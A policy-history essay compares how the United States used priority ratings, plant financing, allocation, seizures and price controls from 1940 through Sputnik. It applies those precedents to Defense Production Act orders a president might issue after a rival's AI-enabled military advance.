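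The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 41–0 on April 15, 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The House bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, offered its text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Earlier defense bills have included DPA legislation, such as the act's 2018 renewal.

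### Three orders an AI lead might prompt

Suppose an American company's AI designs a cheap and very effective military drone, and officials think China will have a similar one within 18 months. Nobody has attacked anyone. The president considers three orders.

**A DX rating for drone chips (level 2).** The Pentagon wants $200 million of chips that a foundry already makes. Military drones plainly count as national defense, and the Commerce Department has delegated to the Pentagon the power to rate such contracts, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. The deputy defense secretary approves the DX rating, and a contracting officer puts it on the order. The president doesn't have to sign anything, and nobody has to declare an emergency or notify Congress under the DPA.

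The cloud company whose chip orders are delayed might argue that the Pentagon is really controlling the civilian chip market and must therefore make the section 101(b) findings. That argument is weak if the order takes 5 percent of the foundry's output, but it would be much stronger if a series of orders took 70 percent. Funding is the more immediate problem, because the drone is a new item and the stopgap funding law doesn't allow the Pentagon to start producing it.

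**A purchase commitment for a motor factory (level 3).** The Pentagon promises to buy $600 million of drone motors over eight years from a factory that a manufacturer has yet to build. The president would normally sign the three findings. The second, that industry won't supply the motors without his help, could be difficult to justify if investors are already eager to pay for the factory.

The $600 million commitment exceeds the $50 million limit, so it also needs an act of Congress or a waiver, which takes only one signature. Its eight-year term is within the ten years that section 303 allows, but the Pentagon can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. The president could therefore meet every requirement in the DPA within hours and still wait months for an appropriation.

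**A halt to civilian car production (level 4, then possibly level 5).** The president wants car plants to stop making cars for a year and make drones instead. He could use section 101(a) to allocate the carmakers' chips, steel and motors to other firms if he first made the scarcity and hardship findings required by section 101(b). Those findings would be plausible for a few advanced chips, but much less so for sheet steel, which is easy to buy in peacetime. He might instead try to allocate the plants themselves as "facilities" and tell them to stop making cars. The word "facilities" is broad enough to support the attempt, but after *Learning Resources* the carmakers would argue that a president needs clearer authority from Congress to close an industry.

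The carmakers would also ask for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had ordered closed in 1942 to free workers and equipment for more essential mining. But the Court relied heavily on the fact that the country had been at war, so the carmakers would have a better case in peacetime.

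Stopping car production would not by itself produce any drones. Section 101(a) applies to any company capable of doing the work, but under the Commerce Department's rules a carmaker could refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directed it to accept. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act would give the government a stronger basis for compelling the carmaker, once Congress had authorized the drones and the 60 days had passed. Title 10 would be faster, but the president would have to assert that war was imminent. If H.R. 7688 were law, he would also have to declare an emergency before taking control of the carmakers' materials, and the controls could last at most 18 months.

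## American mobilization before Pearl Harbor, 1939 to 1941

The United States has made its carmakers stop building civilian cars only once, in February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The government had been able to force them to accept military orders since September 1940, in peacetime. For most of the next 17 months, it paid them and argued with them while letting them continue to build civilian cars.

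Congress granted most of the wartime production powers well before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the government used them unevenly. Level 1 mattered little because Army planners had already surveyed about 30,000 firms by 1940. The other five levels developed at very different speeds.

| Level | When Congress granted the power | Use before Pearl Harbor | What came only afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
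| 2. Priority ratings | June 28, 1940 | Aluminum from March 1941, then other key materials | A system covering nearly all of industry |
| 3. Public money | June 25, 1940 | Government-owned arms plants | Most of the spending |
| 4. Allocation and civilian curbs | May 31, 1941 | Cuts in cars and appliances, and a ban on most civilian uses of copper | A complete halt to car production |
| 5. Compulsory orders and seizure | September 16, 1940 | Three plants, all in labor disputes | Most of the war's 60 or more seizures |
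| 6. Prices, wages and labor | 1942 | Ceilings on used machine tools, and persuasion elsewhere | General control of prices and wages |

### The plan for M-Day

Army planners between the wars expected industrial mobilization to begin on "M-Day", the day the country declared war. They found it inconceivable "in the light of American practice and thinking" that it would start any sooner. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, calls this a mistake, because the government had tried several mobilization agencies by the time war came.

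In August 1939 the War Department set up a War Resources Board, under Edward Stettinius of U.S. Steel, to review the latest mobilization plan. The plan, 18 pages plus annexes, would have put one administrator in charge of the whole war economy. The board endorsed most of it, but had no members from labor or farming, and critics called the plan a scheme to drag the country into war and hand the economy to the military. President Roosevelt disbanded the board that November and classified its report.

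Roosevelt proclaimed a "limited" national emergency in September 1939, as *World War II Mobilization 1939-1943* recounts, but he gave factories no orders. He also signed an executive order that let him create an emergency management office later. According to *Prelude to War*, the opening part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 official history, that order became part of the legal basis for most of the wartime agencies.

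Few Americans felt threatened yet. In a September 1939 poll, 81 percent blamed Germany for the war, but only 9 percent wanted to declare war on it at once. In April 1940, the House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting the number of new military airplanes in the budget from 496 to 57 and removing about $12 million for an air base in Alaska. The House accepted the cuts without much protest, according to *Preparing for Defense*, another chapter of the official history.

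### What Congress did when France fell

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on May 10, 1940, and France asked for an armistice little more than a month later. The British army escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment. Americans who had relied on the French army and the British navy to contain Germany now had only the British navy, and they could imagine losing that too.

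Roosevelt asked for $896 million on May 16 and then made further requests, including one for almost $5 billion on July 10. From June to December the government awarded nearly $10.5 billion in contracts, more than nine times what the Army and Navy had spent on military purposes in the fiscal year ending June 1938.

Congress also granted new powers in June 1940, more than 17 months before Pearl Harbor. On June 25 it allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lender, to build and own arms plants (level 3). Three days later it let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders (level 2).

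In September, U.S. Congress (1940) went much further. Section 9 of the new draft law let the president, through the War or Navy Department, order goods from any company that made them or could make them. The company had to fill the order before all its other work. If it refused, or wouldn't accept a price the department considered reasonable, the government could immediately take over its plant, and the people in charge faced up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The government had to pay the owner fair compensation, but it could use section 9 without a war, emergency declaration or imminent attack.

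Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 was broader and faster to use than its successor, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. Roosevelt therefore had more statutory power to compel manufacturers in peacetime than a president has now.

The military draft helps explain why Congress agreed. Companies had been holding up defense contracts because they were unsure about profits, and some members demanded that the government conscript industry as well as men. Two days before Roosevelt signed the law, AP's *Draft Clause On Industry Strengthened* (1940) reported that new wording gave the government the right to seize plants. Senator Robert Taft, who opposed drafting either men or property, objected that the clause "modifies every concept of American law we have ever had". The episode fits Higgs's argument that conscription makes controls on business acceptable, although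 Congress approved both before any attack on the United States.

### Paying companies to take part

The administration hardly used section 9 to get weapons made. It had to persuade many manufacturers to accept contracts. Some had made munitions in the First World War and then endured congressional investigations. Many more feared being stuck with a plant built for a war that never came.

Tax relief removed some of the risk of building defense plants. Companies had been deducting 5 percent of a plant's cost from their taxable income each year. The Revenue Act of 1940 raised this to 20 percent for new defense plants, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*. The owner of a $10 million plant could deduct $2 million a year instead of $500,000, and so deduct the full cost in five years.

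Labor leaders and politicians accused companies of holding out for concessions in a "strike of capital". Gropman recounts that the write-off plan passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10 in July 1940. Roosevelt insisted on pairing it with an excess profits tax, and Congress didn't finish the law until October 8, more than three months after France surrendered.

The dispute mattered less than either side expected, because public money paid for most of the new war plants. The Defense Plant Corporation, created in August 1940 as a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, could own a factory and lease it to the company that ran it, so the government would be left with the empty building if the war never reached America. British and French orders also paid for American arms factories, and where possible Washington made sure those factories could make equipment to American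 specifications.

### Ratings and rationing in 1941

In January 1941 Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management under William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. When a reporter asked why he didn't want one responsible head, he replied, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." The arrangement was awkward, but Roosevelt needed both business and labor, and each feared that the other would run the defense program.

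The office relied mainly on level 2. Its first industry-wide order took effect on March 22, 1941, and made aluminum producers fill defense orders first. Orders for copper, steel, nickel, rubber and other materials followed. The orders also protected suppliers from liability for breaking civilian contracts, much as the DPA does now. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, the official history's chapter on this period, calls the system "comparatively mild".

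Ratings soon lost much of their value because officials gave the top one, A-1, to too many programs. The Office of Production Management created a higher rating, A-1-A, and then gave that to too many programs as well. It divided the ratings into a scale from A-1-A to A-1-J and later added an AA band above them all, before the system broke down. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a DX rating for everything in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which would probably lose its value for the same reason.

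The military also didn't know how much material it needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of four million would require 25,000 tons of copper over two years, when the real figure was nearly a million tons. A priority rating can put the Army's copper order ahead of others, but it can't correct an order based on a wrong estimate.

Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act on March 11, 1941, allowing Roosevelt to supply countries whose defense he considered vital to America's, and soon provided $7 billion for it. This was government purchasing, closest to level 3, and it gave manufacturers more orders without forcing anyone to accept them.

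On May 27 Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency. The declaration did little to help Knudsen, and a week later the Office for Emergency Management's official bulletin, *Defense* (1941), carried a warning that production plans were too small. The law of May 31 mattered more because it extended priorities to subcontractors and friendly governments. It also let the president allocate scarce materials in the public interest (level 4), so officials could now decide which civilian goods, such as jukeboxes or saucepans, should get spare aluminum.

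The government used this power much more heavily in the fall of 1941. On October 9 it announced restrictions on nonessential construction, and on October 21 it banned copper in most civilian products. It also limited the manufacture of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. All of these orders came before Pearl Harbor, and they directly affected companies and customers who had nothing to do with the military.

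Level 6 hardly got started. The Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, which Roosevelt created in April 1941 under the economist Leon Henderson, had no general power to control prices. It relied on persuasion and threats, which people called "jawbone" control. Used machine tools were an exception. According to the trade paper Surplus Record (1941), Henderson based their price ceilings, which took effect on March 1, on the requisitioning power in section 9. The paper also reported that most dealers thought the prices were fair enough.

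Roosevelt asked Congress for price control legislation on July 30, 1941, but Congress didn't pass it until January 1942. He also rejected a proposal for a food supply office because he didn't want to alarm people. Even with most of Europe under German control, he worried that mobilizing too openly would cost him support.

### Three plants under military control

The government took over factories before Pearl Harbor. In June 1941 workers at North American Aviation, a maker of bombers and training aircraft in Inglewood, California, went on strike for higher pay. Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to take over and reopen the plant, a level 5 action, and the Army returned it to the company in early July.

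But the company's owners hadn't refused to make airplanes. Robert Jackson, who had defended the takeover as attorney general, later wrote in his steel seizure opinion that the company had binding defense contracts and that its managers had all but consented. He thought the takeover was consistent with section 9, even though Congress had written that section for companies that refused orders.

The other two cases involved more reluctant owners. In August 1941 the Navy took over the Federal Shipbuilding yard in Kearny, New Jersey, after the company rejected a federal mediation board's recommendation on union membership. In October the Army took over Air Associates, a small supplier of aircraft parts, after the company refused to reinstate strikers on the board's terms. So the administration was willing to override owners in peacetime, but to end labor disputes that threatened output it had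 already ordered, not to make a car plant produce tanks.

### Why Detroit kept making cars

The best-known plan for converting the car industry came from Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Auto Workers. In December 1940 he proposed that car companies pool their idle machines and build 500 fighter planes a day within six months. The companies would postpone new car models so that skilled toolmakers could prepare the plants for aircraft work. A board drawn equally from government, management and labor would run the program.

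The carmakers replied that their machines weren't accurate enough for aircraft. They also didn't want to share control of their plants with the union. They were partly right about the machines, since much of the wartime aircraft program needed new plants and tools. But once civilian production stopped, the industry converted a great deal of equipment to making engines, tanks, trucks and aircraft parts, so its earlier resistance can't have been purely technical.

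Cars were also selling very well because defense spending had raised workers' incomes. The industry built about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, slightly more than in 1940 and the most since 1937. A company that converted to military production early would have lost customers to competitors that kept making cars. An order covering every company would have solved that problem, but the officials in charge of production came largely from industry and worried about excess capacity after the war.

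In May 1941 Knudsen got the carmakers to agree to cut production by 20 percent for the year starting in August. In July Henderson, who wanted civilian industry to give up far more steel, ordered deeper cuts. The Office of Production Management objected, and Roosevelt had to settle the dispute. In August he moved Henderson's civilian supply functions into that office and put Henderson in charge of the new division. A new Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which included Henderson, would sit above the office and set policy. The government announced further car cuts that month, but according to Gropman, complete conversion to military production was still the "first and biggest item" on the board's agenda on the day of Pearl Harbor.

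The argument ended quickly after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government froze sales of new cars on January 1, 1942. Later that month the War Production Board, led by former Sears executive Donald Nelson, replaced the Office of Production Management. The last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February. Carmakers built about 223,000 passenger cars in 1942, nearly all of them in the first six weeks, and only 139 in 1943.

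### How divided the country was

Americans became much more willing to help Britain than to fight. The share who told Gallup that helping England mattered more than staying out of the war rose from a little over a third in mid-1940 to about two-thirds by early 1941. But in the spring and summer of 1941, only around a fifth would have voted to enter the war against Germany and Italy.

The closest vote in Congress came on August 12, 1941, when the House agreed by 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in the Army beyond their original 12 months. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union seven weeks earlier, and Roosevelt had told Congress that the danger was far greater than a year before. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, the next chapter of the official history, recounts that some members of the House Committee on Military Affairs thought the danger had lessened. The vote may exaggerate opposition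 to arms production, because it concerned soldiers who had expected to go home. The Senate had passed the extension by 45 to 30.

Defense spending was 1.7 percent of national output in fiscal year 1940, 5.6 percent in 1941 and about 38 percent in 1944. Fiscal year 1941 ended in June, and by December the government was spending almost $2 billion a month on the war, or roughly a sixth of national output at an annual rate. Most of that month's spending must have come from earlier contracts, so the country was already preparing on a scale far beyond any peacetime buildup since, although the share of output was less than half what it would be in 1944.

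### Two readings of the record

The United States arguably began mobilizing because a friendly country had collapsed, about 18 months before any attack on American territory. Congress had granted the main powers at levels 2, 3 and 5 by September 1940. American factories delivered 2,200 military airplanes in November 1941, and munitions output more than tripled during that year. According to the official history, without this head start the landings in North Africa might have slipped from 1942 to 1943, and the invasion of Western Europe from 1944 to 1945. That is speculation, but a delay of at least several months seems likely because factories take so long to build.

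On the other reading, until Pearl Harbor the United States made weapons with whatever resources civilians could spare. *Industrial Mobilization* points out that five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, long after Germany had put its unemployed to work. The car industry was still producing for civilians, and the government had neither general price controls nor wage controls.

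Historians emphasize different parts of the mobilization. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) stresses how much of the war economy the government financed, owned and regulated, which makes the laws of 1940 look important. Paul Koistinen's *Arsenal of World War II* (2004) focuses more on how large corporations and the military protected their own power, which makes the delay in converting civilian industry look more important. Maury Klein's *A Call to Arms* (2013) gives more weight to the confusion of overlapping agencies and a president who wouldn't delegate. *Industrial Mobilization for War* (1947), the official history of the War Production Board and its predecessors, credits the earlier agencies with laying the groundwork but treats the slow conversion of civilian industry as a serious failure.

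These accounts are mostly compatible, because Wilson's strongest evidence concerns level 3 and Koistinen's complaint is largely about level 4. The first reading is right about public money, priority ratings and the passage of laws, and the second is right about shutting down a major civilian industry and controlling prices across the economy. The copper ban falls between these cases and counts against the claim that a government won't impose serious rationing on civilian industry before the country is attacked.

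However, German submarines were attacking American destroyers before the copper ban. One fired torpedoes at the *Greer* in September 1941. Another hit the *Kearny* on October 17, killing 11 sailors, four days before the ban. At the end of October, a submarine sank the *Reuben James*, killing about a hundred. Under the strict definition of peacetime, the fall orders came too late to count as peacetime measures. The laws of 1940, the aluminum order, the allocation law and the North American takeover are better evidence of peacetime use of these powers.

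### What an AI lead would share with 1940

Germany's campaign in France was partly a capability shock. Its mechanized forces destroyed what many people had considered the world's best army, which forced Americans to rethink how quickly an enemy could win. But Germany had already used similar methods in Poland, and the House responded by cutting the airplane budget. Americans could dismiss Poland as a weak country and still expect France and Britain to hold. Congress acted when Germany used the same methods to defeat France, which the United States had relied on for protection.

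This comparison counts against the emergency view because it suggests that even seeing a rival use a new weapon on real victims may not be enough to prompt wartime production powers. A rival's AI lead without any conquest would probably be less alarming than the invasion of Poland was. The comparison would be closer if the AI lead appeared to cancel out something that protects Americans now, such as nuclear submarines that an enemy can't find. Every American step in these years responded to a rival's strength, so this period offers no evidence about how a government behaves when it holds the lead itself.

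The law is also different today. Roosevelt needed Congress to grant new powers in 1940 and 1941, during long public arguments about whether he was leading the country into war. A president facing an AI scare could use the existing DPA at levels 2 and 4 without a new vote in Congress. The one-vote margin in August 1941 is therefore better evidence of how divided a frightened country can be than of what a president could do now.

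Public ownership of plants probably carries over best. If a company doubted that anyone would want AI-designed interceptors in five years, the government could pay for the factory and lease it to the company, as it did in 1940. That would be level 3 and would not compel anyone. But it would take time and wouldn't produce more advanced chips in the first year.

The American economy of 1940 also had idle workers and machines. For about a year, military and civilian production could grow together and even help each other, since defense workers bought cars. The administration needed its level 4 powers only once metals ran short. Advanced chip plants have no such spare capacity. A government that wanted a third of their output for a military buildup would have to take it from existing customers, so it would face at the start the kind of fight that Roosevelt could put off until 1941.

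## From the atomic monopoly to Sputnik, 1945 to 1962

In August 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It also had a running war economy, with thousands of officials who knew how to ration steel and rate orders by priority, so it could have used its lead to build a huge permanent arsenal. Instead, it dismantled most of that economy within about 18 months. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. Congress had acted in 1940 because France fell, but neither Soviet advance involved a conquest, so both are closer to what an AI lead would look like.

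### Alone with the bomb

The War Production Board closed in November 1945. Its successor helped factories return to making consumer goods, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of the DPA for the Army War College. After the government abolished price controls, builders of suburban houses had to bid for materials against developers of racetracks and cocktail lounges. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million in two years.

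| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile | Military spending (fiscal year) | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | $83.0 billion | 37% |
| 1946 | 9 | $42.7 billion | 19% |
| 1947 | 13 | $12.8 billion | 5.5% |
| 1948 | 50 | $9.1 billion | 3.5% |
| 1949 | 170 | $13.2 billion | 5% |
| 1950 | 299 | $13.7 billion | 5% |
| 1951 | 438 | $23.6 billion | 7% |
| 1952 | 841 | $46.1 billion | 13% |
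| 1953 | 1,169 | $52.8 billion | 14% |

The bomb counts come from figures the government declassified decades later, and the spending figures from the White House budget office's historical tables. Spending fell by almost nine-tenths in three years. Most of the cuts would have happened without the bomb, because Americans wanted their soldiers home, but the monopoly made them easier to defend. A few bombers with atomic weapons looked like a cheap way to counter the Soviet army. In 1948, the year of the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for about $18 billion for fiscal year 1950. He got $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*.

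The government didn't hurry to build bombs either. In 1946 it shut down one of its three plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, to preserve it. None of the 50 bombs it had in mid-1948 was assembled, and a crew of 39 needed about two days to put one together. President Truman apparently didn't learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947.

Washington did take over the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it. The takeover doesn't fit any of the six levels well, because the government had paid for the bomb project and already owned most of what the law covered. A similar law for AI would take far more from private owners. Still, the act suggests that a government with a lead may care more about keeping it secret than about using it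 to expand other industries.

Truman did use level 5 during the monopoly. In May 1946 he seized the railroads and the soft-coal mines under a wartime labor law that was still in force. The seizures were meant to end strikes and were unrelated to the bomb.

The Soviet Union, which was behind, did start a crash program. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee that could draw labor and materials from almost any part of the economy. Prisoners built many of the plants, and mines in occupied East Germany supplied uranium. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites a CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the project by 1950. But Stalin cut his armed forces by about three-quarters in the first few years after the war, so even the Soviet response was concentrated on one weapon. The Soviet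 program is also poor evidence of how Washington would act if it were behind, since the Soviet state already owned the factories and Stalin didn't need anyone's vote.

### A Soviet bomb and an unfunded plan

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American intelligence had judged that mid-1953 was the most likely date. An Air Force plane picked up radioactive debris within days, and Truman told the public on September 23.

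The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, was an unusually clear capability shock because there was physical evidence of it, it came years earlier than expected, and nobody had been attacked. In October Truman approved an expansion of the plants that made bomb material. On January 31, 1950, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed a crash program. He also asked the State and Defense Departments to review the country's whole strategy.

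The review produced NSC-68, a secret National Security Council paper that Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, and his colleagues finished in April. NSC-68 warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a devastating surprise atomic attack. It called for much larger American forces but did not estimate their cost. Nitze and his colleagues had in mind about $40 billion a year, roughly three times what the country was spending on defense.

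Truman asked for cost estimates and didn't approve the plan. In early May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. Time reported that the request then before Congress was for $13.5 billion. That same month, eight months after the Soviet test, Truman transferred the authority of the National Security Resources Board, which planned industrial mobilization, to its chairman because the board had achieved so little. According to Bell, it had never developed a policy paper for consideration.

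Truman used none of the powers at levels 4 to 6 in response to the test. His main industrial step was to enlarge a nuclear complex that the government already owned. He might have raised the military budget somewhat in 1951 even without a war, because NSC-68 had strong supporters and nine months is a short time in budget politics. He is much less likely to have tripled it.

### June to December 1950

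North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. On July 19 Truman asked Congress for more money and for powers over production. He didn't ask for price and wage controls, but many members of Congress wanted them, partly because shoppers who remembered wartime shortages had begun hoarding. In identical letters to two committee chairmen on August 1, Truman (1950) wrote that he had no objection to such powers if Congress met certain conditions. He signed the DPA on September 8. Congress therefore pushed for level 6 harder than the president did.

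The act followed directly from the invasion. Truman (1951), in his *Special Message to the Congress* requesting its renewal, described it as an expression of national resolve after the attack on Korea. But at first he used it lightly. By Bell's account, he set up agencies to stabilize prices and wages and left mobilization decentralized, while panic buying continued. American troops were advancing, and by October the war seemed nearly won.

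China attacked in force in Korea in late November 1950. On December 1 Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion for the military, in what he said was "not a war budget" (Truman Library, 1950). This brought the total for fiscal year 1951 to $41.8 billion, about three times the amount planned before the war. About $9 billion of the new money was for major weapons purchases and larger arms plants. He also requested $1 billion to expand atomic weapons production.

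Officials had been preparing the request before the Chinese offensive, so China's attack explains only part of the increase. The invasion in June had already loosened budget limits. The biggest change in December was the administration's greater willingness to use controls.

In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency* of December 15, Truman (1950) announced that the armed forces would grow to nearly 3.5 million people, up from fewer than 1.5 million in June. He promised that within a year aircraft production would reach five times its current rate and combat vehicle production four times. Civilian industries would have to cut back, and price controls on some important goods would begin at once, with wage controls in the same fields. The next morning he declared a national emergency and created an Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson,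 the president of General Electric.

General price and wage controls followed in January 1951 (level 6). In July the government began allotting steel, copper and aluminum to manufacturers by the quarter (level 4). The next spring Truman also tried to seize the steel mills (level 5), but he lost in court. In early 1951 he had projected military appropriations of $47.6 billion for that fiscal year and $60.7 billion for the next.

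Truman did not mention the Soviet bomb in either the broadcast or the emergency proclamation. He cited Korea and the danger of further communist aggression. But much of the money went to forces in Europe, bombers and nuclear plants, roughly as proposed in NSC-68, which Truman had adopted as policy at the end of September. The Soviet test seems to have prompted much of the plan, and the war persuaded Congress to fund it. An AI shock could likewise produce no visible mobilization for months, yet make the government's response much larger if fighting then broke out somewhere.

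The events of 1950 support the attack view, even though the rival was the Soviet Union, which hadn't attacked the United States and by a strict definition was at peace with it. Most American officials believed that Moscow was behind the invasion, and Americans were dying in large numbers in Korea. An AI lead with no fighting would put much less pressure on a president.

### The Gaither panel's price list

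The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. The satellite weighed 84 kilograms and only transmitted a radio signal, but the rocket that launched it could carry a warhead to the United States. A second satellite, about six times as heavy and with a dog on board, followed on November 3.

Four days later a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials presented a secret report to President Eisenhower and the National Security Council. Eisenhower had commissioned it in the spring, before Sputnik, to study ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. It became known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The panel thought the danger could become critical by 1959 or early 1960 (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, 1976).

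It gave first priority to protecting and enlarging the forces that would strike back. It recommended that the Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, be able to get perhaps 500 planes off the ground before an attack arrived. It also recommended increasing the planned first force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from 80 to 600 and the planned force of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. These and similar measures would cost $19 billion over five years. A second group of measures, including a nationwide system of fallout shelters and defenses against missiles, would cost $25 billion more.

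At its peak in 1961, the full program would have added about $12 billion to a defense budget of $38 billion a year, an increase of nearly a third. The panel pointed out that the country had devoted 14 percent of its output to defense during the Korean War and that the panel's whole program would take less. But it warned that the shelters would need a great deal of steel, cement and labor, and would probably slow highway construction.

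According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower asked whether the panel was proposing economic controls. His administration had scrapped the Korean War controls on taking office because it thought the economy would grow faster without them. If the country did need controls, he said, "we had better impose them promptly." John McCloy, a banker and one of the panel's advisers, doubted that protecting the bombers and improving air defenses would require controls, but he was less sure about the shelters.

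After a capability shock, Eisenhower considered levels 4 and 6, at least briefly. He had most of the legal authority for level 4. Titles I and III of the DPA were still in force, and so was the national emergency Truman had declared in 1950, which lasted until 1978. Truman had expressly preserved it when he ended the emergencies of 1939 and 1941. Eisenhower would have needed a new law to impose general price and wage controls, since Congress had let that part of the act lapse in 1953.

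### Why Eisenhower refused

He objected partly because he doubted Americans would bear the burden for long. When panel members briefed him on November 4, he told them that people would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but not indefinitely, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). He disliked what he called "government by crisis." At the council meeting three days later, he said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program, whatever it did to their people. A year later he was still warning that much bigger budgets would require a police state to collect the taxes, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1958).

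The National Security Council took up the shelters for decision on January 16, 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records Leo Hoegh, the civil defense chief, defending a $22.5 billion program, about $125 a person, that he thought might save 50 million lives. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who couldn't afford shelters would think the United States was abandoning them. Vice President Nixon predicted "a fantastic boondoggle." Defense Secretary Neil McElroy thought people would support the program only if the administration gave them a terrific scare.

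The president's chief economist, Raymond Saulnier, told the meeting that the construction industry could handle the work and that materials would be available. Budget officials calculated that existing taxes could pay for the panel's most important measures, but that adding shelters would mean a deficit of $19 billion over five years. The council rejected the nationwide shelter program and recorded that cost had been a factor but not the decisive one. Most of those present thought that bombers and missiles would deter a war better than shelters would.

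Secret intelligence also made the danger look smaller. At the same meeting Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, reported that the Soviet Union hadn't tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower guessed that its engineers were having trouble. He had been receiving photographs from U-2 spy planes since 1956, but he couldn't tell the public about them. After a shock over AI, a president might also have secret information that left him more or less alarmed than the press.

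### What he approved instead

In December, in response to the Sputnik shock, Eisenhower agreed to seek an extra $1.26 billion for the current year, mainly for missiles, dispersing the bombers and detecting a missile attack. He believed that about two-thirds of the money was more to "stabilize public opinion" than to meet a real need, and McElroy agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for December 5.

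In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, with an initial appropriation of about $520 million, to manage space and missile-defense research. NASA opened that October with roughly $330 million for its first year. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed that September, provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

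None of these programs directed a manufacturer to do anything. The sums look large compared with the usual science budgets of the time, but small compared with Korean War spending. A later State Department *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records new defense authority of $41.8 billion for fiscal year 1959. That was about 10 percent above the Gaither panel's starting figure of $38 billion, whereas the increase in 1950 had been about 200 percent.

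### Prudent or slow?

Historians have argued about Eisenhower's restraint ever since. Many early accounts shared the view of his Democratic critics, above all John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, that he was a passive president who let the Russians get ahead. Stephen Ambrose disagreed in his 1984 biography of Eisenhower, ranking the calm response to Sputnik among his greatest services to the country. Yanek Mieczkowski also defends him in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013). Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), admires his prudence but faults him for never persuading the public that the country was safe.

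Eisenhower was mostly right about missiles. The "missile gap" that Kennedy campaigned on in 1960 never appeared. In its 1976 foreword to the Gaither report, the Joint Committee on Defense Production called the panel's view of Soviet strength alarmist and said the Soviets probably had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs in 1957. Rushing to build 600 American ICBMs from early, unreliable designs would have wasted a great deal of money.

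Eisenhower's critics have a better case about the bombers. After the council meeting on November 7, the panel's director, Robert Sprague, told Eisenhower privately that on a recent day only a small number of planes could have taken off in time to escape an attack. Fixing this was urgent and fairly cheap, and Eisenhower himself had complained that the planes were being dispersed very slowly. David Snead, in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1999), argues that the panel influenced Eisenhower more than earlier historians thought. Eisenhower's missile decisions support Snead's argument. By January 1960 he had approved 27 ICBM squadrons, up from 13 before December 1958, and 12 submarines armed with Polaris missiles.

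This dispute matters less for wartime production powers than it first appears to, because even the people who called Eisenhower complacent were mainly asking for more money and better management. The Gaither panel wanted higher taxes and curbs on inflation if the government adopted its whole program, but it didn't recommend rationing or taking over plants. Hardly anyone with influence in Washington saw Sputnik as a reason to go beyond level 3.

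### Top priority with nobody attacked

Level 2 has a different history, which began two years before Sputnik. In September 1955 the National Security Council debated whether to give the ICBM program the highest priority because of Soviet progress. Undersecretary of State Herbert Hoover Jr. had heard that about 100 Pentagon projects already had that status, according to the minutes (National Security Council, 1955). Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, therefore wanted to add the words "above all others." Donald Quarles, the Air Force secretary, preferred the looser wording because it gave the Pentagon more room to adjust.

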